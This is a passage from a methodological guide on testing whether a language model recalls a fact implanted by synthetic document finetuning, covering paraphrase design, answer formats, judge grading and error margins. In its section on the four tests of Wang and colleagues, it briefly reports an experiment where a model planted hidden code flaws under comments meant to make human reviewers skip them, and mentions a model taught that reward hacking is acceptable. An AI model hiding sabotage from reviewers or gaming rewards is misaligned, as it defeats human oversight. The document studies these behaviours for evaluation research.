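After fixing the fact and these conditions, the tester lists the forms a request can take. For users' questions about the cake fact, these might include a plain question, an instruction ("Tell me the temperature..."), a question after a sentence of background, and a few search keywords. Each form needs several wordings, and these should end differently, because the last words before the answer can affect it more than the rest of the request.

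A language model can draft the different wordings. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite the instructions for 25 benchmark tasks in three ways. First, they asked it to rephrase an instruction directly. Second, they asked it to describe the task and then write new instructions for it. Third, they split the second method into separate calls and included worked examples of the task. Together, the three methods produced about 200 instructions per task.

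Swapping in synonyms produces more wordings, but they read less naturally. Liu, Xu and colleagues needed 25 versions of each survey question for training, so they had GPT-5.6-Sol write new sentence structures and then replaced single words. One result began "Please elect the statement", and another asked about the reader's "particular standpoints". Both passed the automatic checks. Such sentences may do little harm in training data, but in a test they measure how well a model handles unnatural English.

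The prompt for the drafting model also has to show what kind of answer fits the question. Some of the survey questions were only the beginning of a sentence, which the answer options completed. GPT-5.6-Sol misinterpreted one of these questions when given it without the options, and none of its five rewrites fitted them. All five rewrites worked when the prompt included the options.

Free-text questions can go wrong in the same way. A drafting model given only "What should I set the oven to for a cake?" might rephrase it as "How should I set up my oven for a cake?", and "middle shelf, fan off" is a good reply to that. The tester should tell the model that the answer is a temperature, but probably not that it is 450°F, because a model given the answer may include a clue to it in the question.

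### How a paraphrase goes wrong

A rewording fails most obviously when it changes the question's meaning. "What oven temperature do professional bakers recommend for baked goods?" is close to the original, but it also covers bread, and 450°F is a normal temperature for a crusty loaf. A model that had never seen the cake documents could therefore correctly give the "implanted" answer.

A hint is harder to notice. "How hot do professionals run their ovens to get that dark crust on a cake?" doesn't give the temperature, but the dark crust comes from the training documents and suggests a high one. The extreme case is a prompt that contains the answer. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,106 facts that a small model already knew and kept only the 422 whose answer didn't appear in the prompt, so that a correct reply showed recall rather than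 copying.

Some wordings presuppose the fact being tested. Asked "Why do professional bakers use 450°F for cakes?", a cooperative model may supply a reason without having learned anything. One of Sutradhar and Roger's prompts asks for a trivia question about which film stock gave *The Godfather* its sepia tone. The false fact was that a certain Kodak stock did so, and the prompt already gives half of it by saying that a film stock produced the tone. Another prompt asks how many years separate the founding of Facebook and the invention of Python, "based on this account", and the model's reasoning cited that phrase as grounds for using the date it had been given. Slocum and colleagues try to reduce this problem in grading by instructing their judge not to count answers that merely go along with a task's assumptions, but the judge can't tell how the model would have answered a neutral question.

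A question is harder when it presupposes the true fact instead of the implanted one. Sutradhar and Roger also remark that New York sits on the Atlantic coast, then ask for the best ferry routes for viewing its skyline. The model has to correct the user to stay consistent with the false fact. Sutradhar and Roger count such questions as tests of robustness and exclude them from the other scores, which is a sensible rule for recall tests too.

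Rewriting a yes/no question can reverse which answer agrees with the fact. A model that holds the cake fact should say yes to "Is 450°F right for a cake?" and no to "Is 450°F too hot for a cake?" In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) rewrote yes/no questions with synonyms, antonyms, a phrase that invites agreement, or a stronger version of that phrase. Many models said yes more often when the question invited agreement, and they were especially inconsistent when an antonym reversed the question.

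A model that says yes to everything would score 100% on "Is 450°F right for a cake?" and 0% on "Is 450°F too hot for a cake?", and neither score would measure what it knows about cakes. If a tester must use yes/no questions, writing half of them so that the expected answer is "yes" and half so that it is "no" would bring that model's score to 50%. It is best to avoid negative questions, because a "yes" to "wouldn't you say...?" doesn't always make clear whether the speaker agrees, as *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The same effects can look like changes of opinion. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes apparent shifts in models' moral verdicts to the order of the answers and the phrasing of the question.

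### Checking the drafts

Most machine-written paraphrases are sound, but a fair number aren't. An annotator for Mizrahi and colleagues checked whether each generated instruction was coherent and relevant to its task.

| Benchmark | Paraphrases written | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY (simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme) | 2,429 | 2,186 | 90.00% |
| BIG-bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 2,615 | 2,209 | 84.47% |

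No drafting method was best on both benchmarks. Describing the task first gave 96% acceptable instructions on LMENTRY but 81% on BIG-bench Hard, where it came last. These rates are only a rough guide to what a current model would produce, because GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model and these were instructions for tasks, not questions about facts.

A second annotator checked 375 of the instructions. The two annotators agreed on 95% of the LMENTRY instructions and 92% of the BIG-bench Hard ones, but most instructions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for LMENTRY and only 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard. Careful readers can evidently disagree about which paraphrases are bad, which is a reason to have two people check a small set.

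Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that manual checking was unnecessary for their purpose, because leaving the bad paraphrases in hardly changed how models ranked. But they averaged over about 200 instructions per task. A test of one implanted fact may have ten wordings, so a single bad one can move the score by ten percentage points. If each draft wording independently had a 90% chance of being sound, all ten would be sound only 35% of the time, and if the chance were 84.47%, only 18% of the time.

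Automatic filters help with long lists of paraphrases. Liu, Xu and colleagues used a small model to turn each question and its paraphrase into lists of numbers. They discarded the paraphrase if the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, fell below 0.80. Questions with different meanings can still share nearly every word, as "Is 450°F hot enough for a cake?" and "Is 450°F too hot for a cake?" do, so they also asked the model whether the original answer options still made sense for each paraphrase. For four questions, fewer than five paraphrases passed both checks, and they wrote the rest by hand.

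The baseline run on the model before finetuning can also expose faulty drafts. If that model answers 450°F, the question probably gives away the answer or is about something else. Sutradhar and Roger screened facts in a similar way, keeping only those false claims from two public datasets that the original model rejected.

The finetuned model's answers should play no part in choosing the wordings. A model can fail on a good wording, because tiny changes can have huge effects. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced a comma with a colon in a question about which of two words rhymes with a third, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 8% to 85%. Discarding the comma version as a bad question would have hidden the sensitivity to wording that the test is meant to find.

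### Holding wordings out

Palit and colleagues used held-out wordings in a study of why models lose old facts while learning new ones, and sometimes get them back. They finetuned a model with about a billion parameters on facts about invented people and little-known products. They put 12 of each new fact's 15 phrasings in the training documents and used the other three only to measure recall. For a smaller model trained from scratch, they wrote 25 phrasings and held out five.

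The larger set of invented people had 1,000 members with four facts each, so even with three test phrasings per fact, the average score was based on thousands of answers. For a single fact, three phrasings answered once each could only give a score of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A tester with one cake fact can split the phrasings in the same way, but would need more than three for the test.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) makes it harder to keep test wordings out of the training data, because nobody lists the training wordings in advance. The model that generates the documents may well write an article with an FAQ section that happens to include a test question. The tester has to search the finished documents for each test wording, and also for its last few words followed by an answer.

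When a model is finetuned on several facts, a wording can be new for one fact but already used with another. This matters because, in the capitals experiment, training with a request form on some facts made that form work for others. "Held out" could therefore mean that the training data never used the wording with this fact, never used the wording at all, or never used the request form at all. Anyone publishing a score should say which meaning applies.

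Test questions can leak through a tester's decisions as well as through the training text. If a tester keeps adding documents until the model does well on ten wordings, those ten have shaped the model even though they never appeared in its training data. The tester should use one set of wordings to make such decisions and keep another unused until the end. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly advise developers who pick the best-scoring prompt out of many to test it on fresh examples.

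### Ten wordings for the cake fact

Suppose the fact under test is "Professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes", and the score should measure how the model answers users' direct questions about it. The model answers in free text without extended reasoning, and an answer counts if it gives 450°F as the recommended temperature. Here is what might happen to ten draft questions.

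| Draft | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What oven temperature do professional bakers recommend for cakes? | Keep | Asks for the fact as stated |
| At what temperature do professional bakers say you should bake a cake? | Keep | Same content with a new structure and ending |
| I'd like to follow professional bakers' advice on cakes. What should I set the oven to? | Keep | The background sentence gives nothing away |
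| I'm about to put a sponge in, what should I set the oven to? | Move to everyday advice | Doesn't mention professionals and asks about one kind of cake |
| For cakes, professional bakers preheat the oven to | Move to sentence completions | Same content in another request form |
| My recipe says 350°F, but what do professionals use? | Move to challenges | Contains the original answer |
| Is 450°F too hot for a cake? | Move to yes/no questions | Names the implanted answer, and "no" agrees with the fact |
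| How do professional bakers prepare butter for a cake? | Move to the butter claim | Asks about a different part of the implant |
| Why do professional bakers set the oven so high for cakes? | Reject | Presupposes a high temperature and hints at the answer |
| What oven temperature do professional bakers recommend for baked goods? | Reject | 450°F can be correct without the implant |

Only three of the ten wordings are equivalent, so the tester has to write more. The five that moved to other groups are still useful, and each group gets its own score. If the model passes the three equivalent wordings but fails the sentence completion, the form of the request is a likely cause. If it fails only when the user mentions 350°F, the original answer is probably competing with the implanted one.

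The sponge question is the hardest to place. It sounds more like something a real user would ask than any question in the "keep" rows, and a tester who wanted to know what advice people would get might care about it most. If the sentence at the top had been "Cakes should bake at 450°F", the sponge question would belong in the main group, provided the training documents also applied the claim to sponges and home ovens. The tester has to decide where the question belongs before seeing any answers. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call it equivalent only if the model passes it.

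## Answer formats and grading

Two equivalent wordings can get different scores because of how the tester collects or grades the answers. A program that accepts only the exact answer rejects correct replies in full sentences, but one that looks for "450" anywhere would accept "Never bake a cake at 450°F." The tester therefore has to choose an answer format and a grading method that give two wordings different scores only when the model's answers differ in substance.

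### Four answer formats

| Format | What the tester does | What a high score shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidates | Compares how probable the model finds "450°F" and "350°F" as the next words | The model prefers the implanted answer to the listed rivals | The model might never write either answer |
| Exact generation | Lets the model write and checks for a fixed string | The model can produce the answer unaided | Correct answers in another form count as wrong |
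| Multiple choice | Lists options and asks for a letter | The model can pick out the implanted answer | Guesses and clues raise the score |
| Free text with a judge | Sends each reply to a judge | The model gives the fact in an ordinary answer | The judge makes mistakes, and some replies are unclear |

Ranking needs no judge, because the tester reads the probabilities from the model. Sutradhar and Roger used ranking to check whether training on false facts had damaged a model's ability to tell what is real from what is fictional. They gave the model prompts like "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and measured how likely it was to continue with "real" rather than "fictional", averaging over three wordings and three system prompts (the instructions placed before a conversation).

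Ranking can also detect partial learning. If training raises the probability of 450°F from 0.1% to 30% while 350°F stays at 60%, the model will still mostly write 350°F, but the probabilities will show the change. However, a ranking covers only the listed candidates. If the model gives 2% to 450°F, 1% to 350°F and 97% to other continuations, such as "a moderate heat", the implanted answer ranks first even though a user would hardly ever see it. Ranking also tends to favor answers with fewer tokens, such as "frozen butter" over "room-temperature butter", because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

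Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to write in large numbers. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* used 50 questions per test, fewer than desired, because language models struggled to write enough different open questions about one fact. Multiple-choice questions can vary in their options as well as their wording.

### The four tests of Wang and colleagues

Many SDF studies use or adapt four tests from Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. A language model generates the questions from two descriptions, one of a world where the implanted fact is true and one of the real world. The tests differ in how much of the competing answer the model sees. ("MCQ" stands for multiple-choice question.)

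| Test | What the model has to do | Wang and colleagues, egregious facts | Replication, honey fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | Pick the implanted answer from four options, which need not include the true one | about 80% | 60% |
| MCQ Distinguish | Choose from options that include both the true and the implanted answer | about 60% | 48% |
| Open-Ended Belief | Answer an open question in free text, which a judge grades | about 60% | 78% |
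| Generative Distinguish | Read descriptions of both worlds, reason about them and decide which is real | about 45% | 52% |

The third column is approximate because Wang and colleagues presented their scores in charts. The replication's author read the values for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by eye and adjusted them to match the replication's smaller amount of training. The replication used three passes over 10,000 documents to teach the same model that honey spoils quickly.

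Scores in the third column fall as the true answer becomes harder to overlook. But the honey model did best on open questions, so format alone doesn't determine how hard a test is. Wang and colleagues translated their tests into several languages and got roughly the same results, which suggests that average scores can remain stable despite large changes in wording.

The last test involves no recall, because the prompt contains both answers. It also alerts the model that one description is false, so a low score can hide an effect on behaviour. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues taught a model that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to plant hidden flaws in code. The model sometimes added such comments, even though it scored near zero on Generative Distinguish for that fact. Stating the fact in the prompt had the same effect,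 so finetuning wasn't necessary, but the near-zero score would have been a poor predictor of the model's behaviour.

This test also provides little evidence about wording. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) adapted it for a model they had taught to see reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to earn reward) as acceptable. They had only one pair of descriptions, so they built 20 prompts, each about 30,000 tokens long, by randomising the order. The 20 answers show whether order matters, but they all come from essentially one wording.

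### Why an untrained model beats 25%

A model that picks at random from four options scores 25%, but the model scored about 50% on MCQ Knowledge for the egregious facts before finetuning, according to the replication's reading of the charts. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can sometimes guess the expected answer from the context or phrasing of the question.

For the cake fact, such a question might be "Which oven temperature gives professional cakes their dark crust?", with the options 300°F, 325°F, 375°F and 450°F. A model that has never seen the cake documents could reason that a dark crust needs the hottest oven. The options also make 450°F easier to guess because they leave out 350°F, the answer the model would otherwise choose.

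Without finetuning, the model in the honey replication scored 0% on almost every test, well below the 25% expected by chance. This is probably because it had already learned that honey keeps for years and so avoided answers in which honey spoils. A baseline can be well above or well below the chance rate, so the tester has to measure it.

One way to take the baseline into account is to calculate how much of the possible improvement finetuning achieved:

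(score after − score before) ÷ (100% − score before)

If the original model scores 50% and the finetuned model scores 80%, the rise is 60% of the possible improvement. Using an assumed baseline of 25% instead would give 73%. This calculation assumes that the finetuned model still gives the implanted answer wherever the original model did, so comparing the two models question by question is better when the individual answers are available.

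Baselines can also be high when the true answer is among the options. Wang and colleagues chose newsworthy events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the true events were often more surprising than the invented ones. One pair set a real $500 billion AI infrastructure project called Stargate against a fictional $5 billion project called Gateway. A model trained on neither might well rate the smaller figure as more likely.

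A model can also score well on multiple choice just by going along with its prompt. According to the replication, a model that had seen the false fact only in its system prompt scored around 70% on MCQ Distinguish for egregious facts. It did much worse on free text.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

A model may be able to choose the right answer from a list without being able to produce it. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on medical exam questions, then tested them on unrelated facts the models already knew. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. Accuracy on the non-medical part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, went from 64.82% to 65.51%.

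The two benchmarks cover different facts, so the researchers also wrote multiple-choice versions of some TriviaQA questions. On these facts, exact-match accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The first token of the correct answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking.

Much of the fall in score after finetuning was a grading problem, rather than a sign that the model could no longer recall facts it still recognised. The researchers read 300 of the finetuned model's answers that had been marked wrong on questions the original model had answered correctly. In 77.3% of cases, the answer was too wordy or in the wrong format. The rest included wrong names, refusals and some correct answers that the exact-match rule had rejected. With four worked examples added to the prompt, the finetuned model got 90.0% of the 300 questions right.

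The wordiness may come from the training data, where each medical answer included an explanation. A cake model trained on thousands of articles could learn a similar pattern, such as opening with a paragraph about bakeries. This would lower its exact-match score even when the answer included the cake fact.

Finetuning can lower multiple-choice scores too. Two Qwen models lost 13 and 16 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

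*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides better evidence of a real gap, because it tested newly taught facts and used a judge to grade the answers. The researchers finetuned eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Each fact appeared in ten paraphrased training sentences, none of them questions. The models were then tested on either naming the cure or saying whether a proposed cure was correct.

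The researchers scored the second task by averaging how often the model accepted the right candidate and how often it rejected a wrong one, so a model that always said yes would score only 50%. The wrong candidates also have to be plausible, since rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France takes much less knowledge than rejecting "London".

All the models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, their accuracy was well above chance at checking but near zero at production. The training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the training text, fell steadily throughout and did not reveal this gap. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly. A yes/no or multiple-choice score can therefore be high when a model has had too little training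 to answer an open question, or has since lost the ability.

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones and retrained the models. The models switched to the new answer when they had to produce it, but when asked whether an answer was correct, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. An implanted false fact also replaces an old answer, so the cake model might write 450°F in free text and still answer yes to both "Is 450°F right for a cake?" and "Is 350°F right for a cake?" A tester who asked only the first question would miss that the model still accepts 350°F. Training documents that explicitly call 350°F a mistake might prevent this, since the training data in this experiment never contradicted the old answer.

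### Ambiguous answers and refusals

Some free-text answers agree with neither the implanted fact nor the truth. Slocum and colleagues discard any answer that their judge labels ambiguous. Suppose the cake model gives 40 answers, of which 20 agree with 450°F, 8 agree with 350°F and 12 are ambiguous. With the ambiguous answers discarded, the score is 20 out of 28, or 71%. As a share of all answers, it is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If follow-up questions made every ambiguous answer definite, the score could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

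Discarding an answer makes sense when it has no bearing on the fact, such as a recipe that gives no temperature. Discarding is harder to defend when the answer is ambiguous because the model learned the fact poorly. The judge instructions from Slocum and colleagues, which Sutradhar and Roger quote, classify invented details that match neither version of the world as "ambiguous". An answer of 400°F could then be excluded from the score, although it suggests that the model learned that the temperature is hotter than usual without learning the number.

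Discarding can also make two wordings look different when the model gives the implanted answer equally often.

| | For 450°F | For 350°F | Ambiguous | Score after discarding | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Wording B | 20 | 4 | 16 | 83% | 50% |

Wording B might simply be vaguer, so that the model more often replies without a temperature.

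Refusals cause a similar problem. On open questions about events after the knowledge cutoff, Slocum and colleagues left out about 20% of the finetuned model's replies and 50% of the original model's because they were refusals. If the implanted fact appeared in 90% of the finetuned model's remaining answers and 60% of the original model's, the published difference would be 30 percentage points. As shares of all questions, the scores would be 72% and 30%, a difference of 42 points. Leaving out refusals hides part of finetuning's effect, because finetuning also made the model more willing to answer.

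If a paper publishes how many answers supported the fact, contradicted it, were ambiguous or were refusals, readers can calculate either score. The paper should also state its rule for a pass. Sutradhar and Roger fail any answer in which the model names the prompt as its source for the fact, even if only in its reasoning. Their original model almost always did this when it went along with a fact, so it scored near zero. That rule suits a study of whether a model treats a prompted fact as its own knowledge, but the same answers would have scored higher under a looser rule.

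### How much sensitivity comes from grading

Liu and Meng found that rewording a request can change the style of the reply. With a rigid grader, that change in style also changes the score. Suppose the cake model gives 450°F in 90% of its replies to each of two wordings. One wording produces short replies, and the grader misses 5% of the correct ones. The other produces full sentences, and the grader misses half of the correct ones. The scores are 85.5% and 45%, even though the model gave 450°F equally often for both wordings.

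Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from conventional automatic scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and compared automatic scoring with a judge. The largest difference was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under automatic scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 28 percentage points. With a judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

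The ranking of models also became more stable. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order is the same with every template.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the automatic method compared the probabilities of the answer options. The Gemma-2 result is therefore a reason to be cautious about ranking options as well as about matching strings. The option with the highest probability immediately after the prompt may not be the one the model would give in a written reply.

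A program can be as reliable as a judge if it recognises enough forms of the answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the researchers used a program that recognised equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as with a judge. Temperatures are simpler to check than algebra, so a program for the cake fact could accept "450°F", "450 degrees" and "about 230°C", and pass any reply that mentions two temperatures to a judge or a person.

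The study is weaker evidence about recall of an implanted fact. Its templates changed the instructions, the option labels and the request for an answer, but not the content of the task. The models also hadn't been finetuned on new facts, so most of the tested knowledge had probably appeared in many forms in their original training data.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, answers were consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the questions. On the other seven, the result depended on the template, but gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so the model's average accuracy on the benchmark barely changed.

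On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 88% of questions were consistent, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. People graded the answers, so rigid matching can't explain the inconsistencies. When a test covers a single implanted fact, gains on other facts can't offset losses on that one.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

Replacing a rigid rule with a judge adds another prompt, whose wording can also affect the score. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote four paraphrases of each set of judge instructions and ran five judge models on the original and all four paraphrases, with almost no randomness in sampling. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but can compare more than two sets of ratings.

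| What the researchers compared | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| The same judge prompt run five times | 0.89 |
| People following the reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Judges rating whether answers were correct, with reworded prompts | 0.47 |

The figure of 0.47 is an average across judge models, which ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. A tester could gain a lot by comparing several judges before choosing one.

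Hua and colleagues got much steadier results when they changed the judge model but kept its instructions the same. Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 90.27% with either of two judges. Their judges only had to decide whether a reply matched the correct answer. In Subasic and colleagues' correctness test, the judges rated completeness and accuracy from 1 to 5, which left more room to disagree. Deciding whether a reply recommends 450°F is closer to the matching task. However, a yes/no scale doesn't ensure agreement, because the judges also disagreed on yes/no questions about subjective matters, such as whether a reply was interesting.

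If the same judge grades every reply with the same instructions, a judge that is too strict will usually lower the scores for all the wordings. But many judge prompts include the question the model answered. When the tester rewords that question, the judge's prompt changes too, and a change in the judge's behaviour can look like a change in the model's recall. For equivalent wordings, the tester can avoid this by showing the judge one fixed version of the question with every reply.

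Combining verdicts from several judge prompts also makes grading more robust. Subasic and colleagues tested a selective method that achieved 86% of the robustness of using all five prompts, at about twice the cost of using one. With only a few hundred replies about one fact, a person could read every reply on which the judge prompts disagree.

### Failures that grading can't explain

The failures in the capitals experiment can't be due to the grading rule rejecting correct answers. Under the same rule, the five-form model passed the list entry, and so did the statement-only model after the researchers changed one hidden state.

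Grading can't explain the failure on reversed questions about invented celebrities, because the correct name was no more probable than a random one. It also can't explain why models trained on articles wrote wrong numbers, or why edited models went back to a specific older answer after that answer appeared in the prompt.

SDF models tend to do well on direct questions, so a very low score on one ordinary wording is a reason to read the replies before concluding anything about recall. If the failed replies to a cake question contain the implanted 450°F in an unexpected form, the grader needs fixing. If they give 350°F or various other temperatures, grading isn't the cause of the low score.

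## How many wordings one implanted fact needs

Even with equivalent wordings and sound grading, a recall score is based on a sample of the possible wordings. Someone else would have written ten different wordings for the cake fact, and the model might have passed more or fewer of them. The number of wordings a test needs depends on how much the score would vary from one set to another.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The same reasoning works for a single fact if the supply is all the wordings the score is meant to cover.

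### Two sources of error

Suppose the cake model has a fixed chance of answering 450°F to each wording, perhaps 95% for one and 40% for another. The tester wants the average chance over the whole supply of wordings, and estimates it by collecting K answers to each of V wordings.

The estimate can be off because the chosen wordings are easier or harder than average. The size of this error depends on the *between-wording variance*, which is the square of the standard deviation of those chances. The estimate can also be off because the model's output is partly random, so its answer to the same wording may change from one run to the next. For a wording with chance p, this *answer-sampling variance* is p × (1 − p). It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, where the verdict is always the same.

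The two errors combine as follows:

variance of the score = (between-wording variance) ÷ V + (average answer-sampling variance) ÷ (V × K)

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited wordings would give. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. If many testers each drew their own wordings and put that margin on either side of their score, about 95% of their ranges would contain the score from unlimited wordings.

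K divides only the answer-sampling variance. By asking one wording a thousand times, a tester can measure almost exactly how the model responds to that wording, but learns nothing about how it responds to others. If the chances have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across wordings, a score from a single wording will typically be about 30 points off, however often the tester repeats it.

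### One answer per wording

When the tester asks each wording once, the variance between wordings and the variance from the model's random choices add up to m × (1 − m), where m is the average chance of passing. This is because picking a wording at random and asking it once is a single trial that the model passes with chance m. The total doesn't depend on how much of the variation comes from each source, so the tester can work out the margin from the score alone. These are the margins for a score of 70%.

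| Wordings, asked once each | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | ±28 points |
| 20 | 10.2 points | ±20 points |
| 40 | 7.2 points | ±14 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | ±9 points |
| 323 | 2.5 points | ±5 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many wordings. With ten wordings, a score of 70% hardly rules out anything between 42% and 98%.

Scores near 50% have the widest margins. At 50%, a margin of ±10 points requires 97 wordings and a margin of ±5 points requires 385. Those numbers are enough for any other score too, so a tester can plan the test without knowing anything about the model in advance.

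### New wordings or repeated answers

Repeating each wording reduces the margin of error only slightly for the number of extra answers it takes. Suppose the true average is 70% and the standard deviation between wordings is 30 points. The variance between wordings is then 0.3², or 0.09. The total variance of one answer is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.21, which leaves 0.12 for answer sampling. Each row below has a margin of ±10 points.

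| Answers to each wording | Wordings needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 58 | 116 |
| 5 | 44 | 220 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Unlimited | 35 | Unlimited |

Asking each question wording ten times instead of once halves the number of wordings needed but takes about five times as many calls to the model. If the tester has more wordings available, trying a new one is always a better use of a call than repeating an old one.

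Miller suggests no longer repeating questions once the variance from sampling answers, divided by the number of answers per question, is much smaller than the variance between questions, because more answers then hardly help. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Compared with asking each question once, asking it twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, four times by half and six times by five ninths. Repetition cannot cut it by more than two thirds.

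Good wordings also cost something, because a person has to check that each one asks the same thing. If that cost is high, some repetition pays. The cheapest number of answers per wording is roughly

√[(cost of a wording ÷ cost of an answer) × (answer-sampling variance ÷ between-wording variance)]

If writing and checking a wording costs as much as 20 answers, this comes to about five answers per wording in the example above. Asking 44 wordings five times each would then cost as much as 1,100 answers, compared with 1,701 for asking 81 wordings once each. With short answers and a paid judge, using more wordings could be better.

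### Reading probabilities instead of sampling answers

Sometimes the tester can remove the answer-sampling variance. If the model must reply with a single letter and the tester can read the probability it assigns to each letter, one call per wording gives the exact probability that the tester would otherwise have to estimate by sampling many answers. In the example above, 35 wordings would then be enough for a margin of ±10 points.

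Miller recommends this method whenever the model doesn't have to reason before answering. It suits two-option questions about the cake fact better than free-text questions, where the model could phrase the answer in many ways. But as with any ranking of options, its results may not match what the model would write in a full reply.

Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, makes answers steadier but can change the score. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating a question normally produces the same reply. Suppose the cake model chooses between two letters and gives the letter for 450°F a probability of 60% on every wording. At temperature zero it picks 450°F every time and scores 100%. If the probability were 40%, it would score 0%.

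Temperature zero doesn't remove the error, even when the average score stays the same. In Miller's example, the chances of passing each question are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Temperature zero turns every chance above 50% into a certain pass and every chance below 50% into a certain failure, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Asking each question once at the normal temperature gives the same total variance, but the tester can then reduce it by repeating questions. If the chances run evenly from one third to 100%, temperature zero also raises the average from 67% to 75%.

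Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. Testing at temperature zero still makes sense when that is how people will use the model.

### How much wordings differ

The standard deviation of 30 points was an assumption, and the real figure can be much higher or lower. In the capitals experiment of Jang and colleagues, the model trained only on statements averaged 48% over eight wordings. A tester who tried three of the eight could have reported a score as low as 0.8% or as high as 96%. None of the 56 possible sets of three comes within 11 points of the average, because four of the wordings work and four don't, so any set of three has more of one kind than the other.

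The standard deviation between those eight wordings is nearly 50 points, which is about as large as it can be. At that level almost all the error comes from the choice of wordings, so a margin of ±10 points would take about 95 wordings, no matter how many answers the tester collected for each. The scores are averages over 300 facts, which smooths out some differences, so scores for a single fact would typically vary at least as much.

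Most of the spread comes from mixing request forms. Scores on the four wordings that end in "of X is" have a standard deviation of only 6 points, and the average of any three is between 92% and 96%. A tester who wants a score only for sentences like these needs far fewer wordings than one who wants a score for every kind of request.

If the score has to combine several forms, the tester can reduce the margin by fixing each form's share of the wordings. For example, a model might pass 95% of direct questions and 5% of list entries, with both forms counting equally. Forty wordings drawn at random from the two forms give a margin of ±15 points, because the draw might contain 24 direct questions instead of 20. Writing exactly 20 of each cuts the margin to ±7 points.

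Scores can also vary widely between wordings that are all ordinary instructions. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), models sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number or a location. GPT-4o mini was right 81% of the time when the prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer, but 55% of the time when the prompt asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 39% to 76% across all the prompts. These scores are from a sorting task and models without an implanted fact, so they don't show how large the spread will be for cakes, but they make it risky to assume it will be small.

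### Near-duplicate wordings

The formula for the margin assumes that each wording is an independent draw from the supply, but wordings made from the same template aren't independent. If the model fails "What oven temperature do professional bakers recommend for cakes?", it will probably also fail the version with "advise" in place of "recommend", so the second question adds little information.

A calculation from survey sampling shows how little. Suppose a test has n questions, with m from each template, and the results of two questions from the same template have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that one result doesn't help to predict the other, and 1 means that they always agree. The test then carries the information of

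n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent questions. This is the *effective number of wordings*. For 50 questions with a correlation of 0.5 and a score of 70%, it works out as follows.

| Division of the 50 questions | Effective number | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates, 1 question each | 50 | ±13 points |
| 25 templates, 2 questions each | 33 | ±16 points |
| 10 templates, 5 questions each | 17 | ±22 points |
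| 5 templates, 10 questions each | 9 | ±30 points |

A tester who used five templates and ignored the correlation would report a margin of ±13 points when the real one is ±30. Adding more questions from the same five templates would barely narrow the real margin, because at this correlation five templates can never give more precision than ten independent questions.

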